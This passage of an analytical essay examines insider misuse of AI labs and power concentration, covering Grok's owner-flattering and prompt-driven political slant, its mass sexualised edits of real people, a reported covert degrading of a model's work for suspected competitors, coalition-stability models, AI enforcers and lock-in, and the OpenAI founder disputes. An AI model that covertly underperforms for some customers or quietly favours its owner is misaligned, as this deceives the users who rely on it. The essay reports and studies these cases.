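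Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody intended this, although it looks like a small case of an AI system obeying one person. The prompt he got Grok to repeat included an instruction to find sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk. His best guess was that the model had information about who owned xAI and treated the owner's views as relevant when someone asked for its opinion. When he instead asked whom "one" should support, Grok searched more broadly and produced a table comparing the arguments. A few days later, xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

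The evidence therefore proves that a model can favour its owner, but not that anyone has deliberately misused one. Because this bias can arise without anyone planning it, an investigator who found it would still have to work out where it came from before calling it a secret loyalty.

The same difficulty arose in November 2025, when Grok began claiming that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and could beat Mike Tyson at boxing. Musk blamed users for manipulating it with their prompts. Nobody has shown that anyone at xAI asked for the flattery.

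### Editorial choice or abuse?

Musk also changes Grok openly. According to WBUR (2025), when Grok's answer to a question about the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation, he promised to fix it by morning, and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

The New York Times tried to measure the overall effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that a business version of Grok without these prompts gave much more neutral answers. This suggests the slant came mainly from the prompts rather than the training.

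Prompts are a crude way to change a model's politics. Earlier that July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI then removed the instruction, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Musk presumably wanted a less progressive chatbot, but there is no reason to think he wanted one that praised Hitler.

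An owner is generally entitled to give a chatbot a political slant, as newspaper owners have long done with their papers, and a rival could sell a left-wing chatbot. The problem is that xAI advertises Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", so users may not realise whose preferences its answers reflect. Musk has publicly promised to fix particular answers, which makes his influence less secret, but most users probably don't read those promises.

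Governments also influence what chatbots tell people. In August 2024, after several US state election officials complained about false information on ballot deadlines, xAI made Grok direct users to an official voting website. Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. Both changes were lawful where they happened, but the first corrected an error about voting and the second is political censorship, so legality alone is a poor test of misuse. It also matters whether users know about the change, whether they can easily switch to another service, and whom the change harms.

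### The sexualised images

The most harmful Grok case involved sexualised images rather than politics. In late December 2025, X users discovered they could tag Grok under a photo of a real person and ask it to remove most of the person's clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

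Former employees blame management's decisions. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen of them. It reports that xAI loosened its limits on sexual material to attract users, and that X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people. According to a source quoted in Gold's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, Musk told staff at a meeting in the weeks before the images spread that he was unhappy about restrictions on the image generator.

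Musk said in January that he knew of no naked underage images made by Grok, and that it refuses to produce anything illegal. X and xAI announced that they would block such edits of real people in places where the images are illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues report that US users of the Grok app could still make these edits afterwards.

The courts have not yet decided who is responsible. New Mexico sued Musk and xAI on 1 December 2026, alleging that they released Grok without adequate safeguards despite warnings from employees, testers and users. Virginia and Oregon had filed suits the week before, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026).

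The images are well documented, but Musk's personal role is less so because much of the evidence comes from anonymous former staff. One named witness, the writer Ashley St. Clair, said he often showed her messages telling engineers to make Grok more "based" (slang for defiantly unprogressive), but she is in a custody dispute with him. If the former employees are right, this kind of failure is more worrying than the May prompt change, because the people at the top wanted fewer restrictions and so nobody had to evade a review. Their motive seems to have been growth, and Grok's average daily downloads rose by 72% in the first weeks of January.

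### Cases at other labs

Fewer cases are public elsewhere. The closest may be Anthropic's covert weakening of Fable 5 for suspected competitors. A company may refuse to help its competitors, but customers who aren't told they are getting worse work can't adjust for it or switch to another provider.

Employees at other labs have also been dismissed or charged over bets. In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed a worker for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The analytics firm Unusual Whales identified 77 suspicious bets on OpenAI-related events, made from 60 accounts, using the public ledger on which the betting site Polymarket records trades. A suspicious bet doesn't prove that an employee placed it. In June, US authorities charged a Google employee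 with insider trading after he won more than $1 million on the same site, according to Hively's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (2026).

Both cases show that AI companies, like other large companies, employ some people who may put their own profit ahead of their duties. Neither case involved altering a model or using one for a forbidden purpose. Outsiders could see the bets, but no public ledger records what employees do with an unreleased model.

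### What insiders did with other powerful systems

The longer record of technology companies and intelligence agencies is a better guide to how people behave when they have privileged access. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had watched thousands of videos from the cameras of at least 81 women. A colleague reported it in 2017, but a supervisor at first dismissed the complaint. According to *An Ugly Truth*, a book by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, Facebook sacked 52 employees between January 2014 and August 2015 for looking at users' data for personal reasons, and many of them were men looking up women.

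Staff have also spied for their employer. In December 2022 TikTok's owner, ByteDance, admitted that employees had obtained journalists' user data while trying to identify the journalists' sources inside the company. It dismissed four people. Forbes had published allegations of such monitoring two months earlier.

US prosecutors say a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, looked up the data of more than 6,000 users in 2015 on behalf of Saudi Arabia, whose government wanted to identify its critics. Twitter reportedly learned about him from Western intelligence officials. He left for Saudi Arabia before he could be arrested and has not stood trial. In 2022, a jury convicted a second employee, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a Saudi agent. He had received a luxury watch and at least $300,000.

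Intelligence agencies have the same problem with their staff. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency (NSA) told a senator about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused its surveillance powers. Several cases involved partners or former partners. One man had listened to foreign women's phone calls, and the agency found out because a woman he was seeing suspected him. Another searched for a former girlfriend's emails on his first day with access, and the agency caught him in an audit within days. Others confessed, some of them during lie-detector tests.

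Curiosity, jealousy or money motivated most of these people. Their conduct supports the claim that some people with privileged access will abuse it, even under strict rules. But it provides little evidence about whether an AI executive would try to seize a state, which would require much more ambition and a willingness to risk far worse punishment. The Saudi case is the closest to this larger fear, because a government recruited a company's employees instead of breaking into its systems. Somebody who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in an AI model might also recruit insiders.

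### The cases nobody finds

These cases came to light haphazardly, through a botched edit, a suspicious lover, an alert colleague or a tip from a spy agency, so there must be others that went undetected. If the NSA had caught one offender in four, its 12 known cases would imply 48 in total, but nobody knows the true fraction. Careless people are more likely to get caught, so the known cases probably make insiders look less competent than they are.

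This doesn't mean abuse is common. Tens of thousands of people worked at the NSA during that decade, so even 48 offenders would have been a tiny share of them. A reliable rate would require knowing how many people had access and how many offenders escaped notice, and we have neither number for AI labs.

Misuse through changes to a system prompt should be among the easiest kinds to find, but most labs don't publish their prompts. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no published prompts for the frontier systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps, and xAI published Grok's. But when xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, it quoted an instruction that Willison could not find in the history of its published prompts. If somebody changed a model through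 its training instead, there might be no suspicious instruction for outsiders to find.

Employees are better placed to notice, but they may have reason to keep quiet. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Another former employee said of working at xAI, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants", as quoted by The Decoder. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). The three dispute that account. Whoever is right, an employee who finds something strange in a model now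 has to wonder whether reporting it will get them fired.

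## Why do small ruling groups fall out?

People who share power can promise not to turn on one another, but they usually can't make the promise binding. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. Business partners can sue each other, but the members of a military junta have no court above them, so each has to guess what the others will want to do once the balance of power shifts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that backing out is impossible or leaves one worse off. A commitment is credible if other people believe it will hold.

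Suppose two people share control of something worth 100. A fight would destroy 20 and leave the winner with the other 80. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 from a fight, and both would do better with a deal that gives the first person 55 and the second 45. But suppose the first person's chance of winning will rise to 80% next year. A fight will then be worth 64 to him, more than the 55 he agreed to, so he will have a reason to break the deal. The second person could expect only 16 from a fight next year, so he does better to start one now, even though both would have preferred the deal. James Fearon used this kind of reasoning in 1995 to explain why states sometimes go to war even though war leaves them with less to share.

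People who help somebody take power are often at risk of being removed afterward. Svolik notes in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that Iraq's Baath Party got rid of its military accomplices immediately after taking power in 1968. One of them had become prime minister and lasted 13 days. Saddam Hussein, who helped to remove him, pushed out the president eleven years later.

### A model of who expels whom

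In a group of three or more, members also have to consider which allies might turn on them later. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin worked out the consequences mathematically in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) and published a later version as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008).

In one model, each member of the ruling group has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows and which could represent soldiers, money or followers. Any faction with more than half of the group's total power can expel the rest, who lose everything and can't come back. The remaining members divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each wants the others who remain to have as little power as possible. Nobody can make a binding promise not to expel an ally later, and everybody thinks ahead.

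A ruling group is self-enforcing if no faction is both strong enough to expel the rest and able to hold together afterwards. To find out whether a group of four is self-enforcing, one has to check every possible group of three, two and one inside it. A single ruler always passes. A pair always fails, because the stronger member has more than half of the power and can expel the weaker one. (The model sets aside exact ties.)

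Suppose a group has three members with powers 3, 4 and 5, and a faction needs more than half the total of 12. No member has enough power alone, but any two do together. Once a pair had removed the third member, however, the stronger of the two would remove the weaker. The member with 3 therefore refuses to join either of the others, and the member with 4 refuses to join the member with 5, so all three stay even though none trusts the others.

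If a fourth member with power 10 then joins, the total rises to 22 and a faction needs more than 11. The newcomer is the strongest member but still needs an ally, and anyone who helped him expel the others would be expelled next, since he has more than half of the power in any smaller group he joins. The first three have 12 between them and already know that their group is stable, so they expel him.

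He would have been safer with less power. If he could drop to 2, he and the members with 3 and 4 would together have 9 out of 14, enough to expel the member with 5. They would prefer this trio to other stable ones because each member gets a larger share of the spoils in a weaker group. With 13, he would outweigh the other three combined and could rule alone. A member whose power is rising is therefore in danger until he is strong enough to expel everyone else, which gives him a reason to hurry or to hide his strength.

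In the model, one member can also be dominant from the start. If the three members have powers of 2, 2 and 5, the strongest has more than half of the total of 9 and expels the other two, who can't stop him even by acting together.

Making expulsion harder doesn't always prevent it. Suppose a faction needs more than two-thirds of the power to expel someone, instead of more than half. In the group with 3, 4 and 5, the two stronger members have 9 out of 12, so they can still expel the third. Under the old rule, the member with 4 would have refused, because the member with 5 could then have expelled him. Under the new rule, 5 of the remaining 9 isn't enough to do that, so he can safely join in expelling the weakest member.

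### Why three and seven are stable

If the members of a ruling group are nearly equal in power and a simple majority can expel the rest, the group is stable only if it has 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on members. Each size is one more than twice the previous size.

| Members at the start | Stable faction that can expel the rest | Members at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The stronger member alone | 1 |
| 3 | None | 3 |
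| 4 to 6 | Three members | 3 |
| 7 | None | 7 |
| 8 to 14 | Seven members | 7 |
| 15 | None | 15 |

A group of four is unstable because any three members have about three-quarters of the power and can expel the fourth, then stay together. In a group of seven, three members have only about three-sevenths of the power, so they need at least one ally to expel the rest. But the resulting group of four would shrink to three, so the member who would be expelled next has good reason to refuse. Recruiting a fifth or sixth member doesn't solve this, because groups of five and six also shrink to three. The members who expect to be expelled next withhold their support, and the remaining three are too weak to expel anyone.

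Under majority rule, a stable group always becomes unstable if it gains or loses exactly one member, even if nobody becomes more ambitious. A newcomer either has more power than the rest of the group combined and can expel them, or has less and can be expelled. If one of three members dies, the remaining two are an unstable pair, and if one of seven dies, three of the remaining six can expel the others.

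The 2006 paper predicted that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) studies whether a voting rule would survive a vote on replacing it, and reaches similarly small numbers. Under one set of assumptions, the only rules that survive are rule by one person, majority rule among three, and rule by one person who needs the agreement of at least one of several partners. The two papers single out one and three using quite different mathematics, but neither result is evidence about real juntas.

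I don't expect the exact sizes to hold in practice, because nobody can measure a general's power to within a few per cent, and people who lose power sometimes regain it.

 

Anthropic's founders vote as a group of seven, which is one of the model's stable sizes. But the model doesn't really apply to them, because courts can enforce their agreements, and a founder who fell out with the rest would normally keep a fortune in ordinary shares. It would fit better if AI ever made such a group too powerful for courts to restrain.

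### How autocrats lose power

Dictatorships come closer to the model's assumptions. Of the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, Svolik could establish what happened to 303. Insiders removed 205 of these, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

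The figure of 205 out of 303 leaves out leaders who died naturally, lost an election or handed over to an heir, so the share of all dictators who fell to their colleagues is below two-thirds. It also doesn't measure how often ruling groups fall out, because it doesn't count the years in which they held together. Svolik counts anyone from the inner circle, the government or the forces of repression as an insider, so some of the 205 fell to officers who had never shared power with them.

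SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, which extends Svolik's data to 2012, reports that since the Cold War the share of autocrats ousted in revolts has risen from 4% to 12%, while coups have declined considerably. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, attribute part of the decline to the changed aims of Western powers. Military regimes also fell from 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to less than 10% when the paper was written. Insiders are still dangerous to a dictator, but Svolik's 68% figure partly reflects a period when military governments were much more common.

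In Svolik's account of dictatorship, no independent authority can enforce an agreement between the ruler and his allies, and either side may resort to violence. The allies' only real protection is the threat to remove him. But rebellion is risky, so they may let him get away with a small grab for power, and then another. If he succeeds often enough, they can no longer stop him. Svolik calls the regime a contested autocracy while the allies can still remove the ruler, and an established autocracy once they can't. Stalin moved from contested to established autocracy and died in office of a stroke. Svolik expects such transitions to happen regularly but not often, since most rulers who attempt one provoke their allies into rebelling first.

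Committees and fixed rules can help keep a ruling group together. If the leaders meet regularly and everyone knows who decides what, a power grab is easier to see, and a harmless decision is less likely to look like one. Svolik found that such institutions made ruling coalitions more stable. But they work only while the leader's allies are strong enough to punish a power grab they detect. In China, rules on collective leadership constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who were roughly the equals of their colleagues, but not Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping. Since Svolik's book came out, China has abolished presidential term limits, and Xi Jinping has begun a third term.

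### Rome and Moscow

The First Triumvirate, a private alliance of Julius Caesar, Pompey and Crassus that dominated Roman politics from about 60 BC, fits the coalition model well. Crassus died in battle in 53 BC, leaving only Caesar and Pompey, and four years later the two were at war. Caesar won and became dictator. Other things also drove the two men apart, including the death of Pompey's wife, who was Caesar's daughter.

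The Second Triumvirate fits the model less well. Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus took power together in 43 BC. In 36 BC Lepidus's soldiers deserted to Octavian. Octavian removed Lepidus without needing Antony's help, and defeated Antony five years later. In the model, each member's power is fixed, but Lepidus lost most of his when his troops changed sides.

After Stalin died in March 1953, the Soviet leaders repeatedly expelled one another. By June they had arrested Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, and in December they had him shot. In 1957 a majority of the Presidium, the party's top committee, tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev. He insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could do so, and the defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, had military aircraft fly its members to Moscow. The Central Committee backed Khrushchev, who then expelled his main opponents. Four months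 later he dismissed Zhukov too. In 1964 his remaining colleagues removed him.

Khrushchev survived in 1957 by moving the decision from the Presidium, where he had lost the vote, to the larger Central Committee, which had the authority to overrule it. He also had an ally who could get the committee's members there in time. In the coalition model, whose power counts and how much is fixed in advance, but real factions fight over it.

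Joseph Torigian's 2022 book on the Soviet and Chinese successions goes further, arguing that prestige and control of armed force decided these struggles and that offering colleagues attractive policies did little. Beria became a reformer after Stalin's death, but nobody was going to trust him after his record of mass murder. In a review of the book titled *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, the political scientist Shih accepts much of this but thinks Torigian gives too little weight to institutions. Generals who commanded hundreds of thousands of troops didn't try to take the top position themselves because the party's control of the army was so deeply ingrained. Shih also points to research suggesting that people can make rules more credible by following them for long enough, even without outside enforcement. That would partly solve the commitment problem, but slowly.

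Losing a power struggle also became less dangerous after Beria's execution. Molotov, one of the losers of 1957, became ambassador to Mongolia, and Khrushchev retired on a pension after he was ousted. In the model, by contrast, people who lose a power struggle lose everything. Leaders who expect to survive a defeat have less reason to strike first out of fear. Khrushchev's successor, Leonid Brezhnev, stayed in office for 18 years, until he died.

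### One member with most of the AI

Forethought points out that if one member of a ruling group controlled most of its AI, he could replace even his closest allies with loyal systems. He would also have less to fear from his allies. In the group with powers 3, 4 and 5, AI that added 3 to the strongest member's power would give him 8 out of 15, enough to expel the other two.

Rulers who depend on soldiers also have to worry about them. Svolik describes how armies that become indispensable demand money, privileges and a say in policy. Dictators often protect themselves by choosing loyal people over able ones, as Egorov and Sonin (2026) discuss in their research survey, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*. A ruler with an AI workforce that was both obedient and competent would not have to make that choice.

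The most dangerous time might come before any of this is complete. In the example of the two people sharing 100, the fight starts because both can see that one of them is about to become much stronger. AI progress could cause such a shift within months. Colleagues who saw one member gaining exclusive use of a powerful system might try to remove him while they still could, and he might expect this and move against them first. They might also be wrong about him, since others can't easily tell what someone is doing with an AI system.

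No AI executive is in this position today. A chief executive who drove out every rival inside the company would still need engineers and have to obey the courts. The argument is about what could happen if those restraints stopped working.

### Could AI enforce a power-sharing agreement?

AI might instead supply the independent enforcer that Svolik's dictators lack. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, considers a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. People who disagreed about values but were willing to compromise could design AI systems to pursue the compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it. No member could later break the agreement by becoming stronger than the others, because the enforcer would be stronger still.

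The enforcer would have to keep to the original terms for a long time. Human guards and judges have ambitions of their own, grow old and hand over to successors who see things differently. The paper suggests several ways AI could avoid this. Its owners could store the original system in many places and use error correction to keep the copies exact. In a difficult case, they could start a fresh copy that had never had the chance to drift, or ask many copies and take the majority view. Other AI systems could supervise the ones in daily use and test them in simulated crises.

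Using AI to watch the members of a small group would be cheap. The paper estimates that in 2022, renting enough chips to match or exceed the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, it would cost under $3,000 a day to have a separate AI system with that much computing power watch each of twelve leaders around the clock. The hard part would be making a system that all twelve can trust.

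The paper expresses confidence that information can be preserved and that a dominant institution could defend itself. It expresses less confidence that anyone can give AI the intended goals and stop them from drifting, but rates this as more likely than not to be possible with enough time and effort. It also assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which no group of company leaders is close to having. Its claims are mostly about what would be feasible, not how likely it is.

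Each member would also need to know that the enforcer had no secret loyalty to one of the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about commitments between countries, says several technical problems must still be solved before one side can prove to another what its AI systems will do. Members of a small group could at least build the system together and inspect each other's work, which would be harder for rival states. But the member who understood the technology best would still have an advantage.

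The timing of an agreement also matters. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses bargains between humans and AI, but its reasoning carries over to humans whose power is diverging. An agreement has to bind a party that may later be able to outthink the people or systems enforcing it, and its terms reflect the balance of power when it was made. It is therefore most likely to work if the weaker side insists on it early, while that side still has bargaining power. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* similarly argues that such deals must be made early or not at all. Members of a group might not know early enough which of them will become weaker.

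Binding commitments can also make conflict worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions that people or countries might irrevocably commit to retaliating against an attack, even if doing so would hurt them too. This could deter attackers, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the same ability enables extortion and brinkmanship, and can leave people unable to back out if something goes wrong. A member of a ruling group who could bind himself to wreck the project unless he got his way would have a powerful threat.

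Even before an AI enforcer exists, a ruling group could use simpler AI systems for monitoring. A system might alert every member whenever someone started an unapproved training run or changed who had access to the weights. It would keep members informed, as regular committee meetings do in Svolik's account, but probably faster and in more detail. As with those meetings, the other members would still need the power to stop whatever they discovered.

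### Instability and lock-in

Disputes within a ruling group are dangerous because they can turn violent and control may pass suddenly to whoever wins. The civil war between Caesar and Pompey killed many people who had no part in their rivalry. A fight over a powerful AI system could also tempt each side to use it before it was safe to do so.

But quarrels have also limited what rulers could do, and sometimes brought relief to the people they ruled. Beria ordered a large amnesty for prisoners within weeks of Stalin's death, while Stalin's heirs were still competing. A ruling group that could never split would have less reason to make such concessions, and outsiders could not hope that a faction would seek their support.

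If AI made the group permanently stable, its choices might become permanent too. Lock-in means that a distribution of power or a set of values can no longer change, though some definitions are looser. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that powerful people might keep society a certain way even if it could be changed. In Forethought's summary of that paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among the developments that could have extremely long-lasting effects. He isn't very confident that they will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

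Past regimes that wanted to last forever failed for reasons that AI might remove. Foreign armies defeated some, and others changed course when a leader died. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age. This fits Svolik's data, in which rivals are a major danger to dictators. If an AI enforcer dealt with the rivals, old age would be one of the main remaining causes of a change of ruler, and AI systems don't age.

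A group could drift into lock-in without meaning to. AGI might speed up technological and political change so much that leaders would want far more stability to be safe during their own lifetimes. They might first build institutions to last a few decades. Once the monitoring and enforcement were in place, extending them for centuries could take little extra effort. The group might never explicitly decide to lock in the future, so outsiders might have no obvious moment to object.

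Stability can be good. People may want to protect basic rights permanently, and the same surveillance that protects a ruling group could catch someone plotting a coup. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good for an institution to withstand everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Seizing power by force would then be very hard, but voters could still replace the people in charge. However, a small ruling group would decide which sources of change to approve, and it would have little reason to include one that could remove its members.

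## What has happened among the founders of AI labs?

The founders of AI labs have fallen out many times, but they can go to court and other companies are eager to hire them, so the losers have fared far better than Beria, who was executed. Their lawsuits have made much private correspondence public, most of it about OpenAI. Anthropic's founders may have had equally bad disputes that remain private because no lawsuit has exposed them.

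### Musk and the 2017 negotiations

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. By the summer of 2017, they and two other founders, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and the engineer Greg Brockman, agreed that it needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars for computers. They then spent about six weeks arguing over who would control that company. OpenAI published many of their emails about this in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) while it was fighting Musk in court, so the selection favours its side.

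Musk wanted to appoint four directors, while the other three founders would hold three seats. He wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would have given him a quarter of the votes. But each new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors. Musk's appointees could therefore have blocked every addition to the first board of seven, and he could have kept his majority for as long as he wanted.

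A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. He had said he didn't want that, but after watching him negotiate they thought control was extremely important to him. Musk had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was close to AGI, the company would matter more than anyone who might quit. This is the commitment problem again, since Musk was promising to share control later, when nobody could hold him to it.

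They had doubts about Altman too. They wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements, that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and that they weren't sure AGI was his main motivation. They asked how AGI connected to his political goals. They also criticised themselves for ignoring the question of control because they expected their shares to be worth a lot.

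Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit.

Musk says he was deceived. A 2025 order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarises his allegation that Altman and Brockman took advantage of his altruism to get him to fund the project. His lawyers quoted Brockman's private notes from November 2017, in which Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that Musk would be right to say they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit.

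OpenAI published longer extracts from the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and argued that Musk's lawyers had omitted the context. By its account, Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's demand that he commit to the non-profit, and never did, because he thought the promise would be a lie if they converted it a few months later. That is a fair reading, but the notes also include the words "we want him out", so Musk was right that his partners hoped to go on without him. Both sides' quotations are genuine but selective. Musk himself had told the others in September that they needed to change from a non-profit to some kind of company that was still essentially philanthropic.

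OpenAI also alleges that Musk talked about his children controlling AGI after him, which Altman repeated in court, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). It further alleges that in early 2017 Musk got several OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Brockman, to spend significant time fixing Tesla's self-driving software, and then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. If the second allegation is true, it is a small example of abuse, since a donor used a charity's staff to help his own company. However, OpenAI has an obvious interest in making Musk look bad.

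Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. He had given $38 million and, according to Brockman's notes, had complained of providing about 70% of the cash. In their email, Sutskever and Brockman had praised Altman for counterbalancing Musk and admitted they were much worse at it. After Musk left, they were the people best placed to counterbalance Altman, who became chief executive in 2019.

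### The split that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six colleagues. He has said he wanted to pursue his own vision of how to develop AI safely, with people he trusted, and that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

Sutskever gave a less flattering version on 1 October 2025, when Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers questioned him under oath. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He thought they were unfair but admitted he didn't know exactly what they were.

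Both versions can be true. Someone who thinks a lab is heading in a dangerous direction will want the authority to change it, and the person he would replace will see this as a power grab. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence how much of the split was about safety and how much about who would be in charge, and the people involved may not have known either.

### Five days in November 2023

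Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. It wasn't feasible until several directors left for unrelated reasons and Altman's friends no longer had an obvious majority. OpenAI's board shrank from nine members at the start of 2023 to six by the autumn: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the independent directors now had a majority with four votes, which would not have been enough on the nine-member board. Much as in the coalition model, the group became unstable because some of its members left.

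The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He didn't send it to the whole board because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever didn't check her accounts with the other people they concerned. When a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. This doesn't mean the accusations were false. Murati said under oath in 2026 that Altman would say one thing to one person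 and the opposite to another, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Toner also testified about "a pattern of behavior" (Fortune, 2026).

On Friday 17 November 2023 the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Murati became interim chief executive. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, signed the letter, and so did Murati. Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

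During the weekend the directors also considered merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever didn't know which side had proposed it. He remembered a call with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, in which Anthropic expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered Toner as the most supportive director, but this is one participant's memory of a chaotic weekend nearly two years earlier.

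He also described a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't come back, which they thought would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. That answer is defensible for a charity whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity, but it had no hope of persuading people whose jobs and shares depended on the company.

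Altman's defenders can point to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new directors commissioned. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the review found that a breakdown of trust led to the dismissal, that the old board had acted within its powers, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman said he should have handled a disagreement with a director more gracefully. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never got a clear explanation of what Altman had been less than candid about, and called the board's conduct "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

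Sutskever voted to remove Altman, then expressed regret and voted to reinstate him. His opinion of Altman had apparently not changed. In 2026 he testified that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI (93.5 The Lloyd).

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year. He sought more than $100 billion in damages, payable to OpenAI's non-profit, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. He also asked the court to undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. If he had won, a founder who had left eight years earlier could have changed who ran one of the world's leading AI labs.

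The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May a jury of nine deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it (Michigan Public (2026)).

The time limits for suing were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk filed on 5 August 2024 and argued that he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known far earlier. It had sent him a draft announcement of its for-profit arm in 2019, and he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in that arm.

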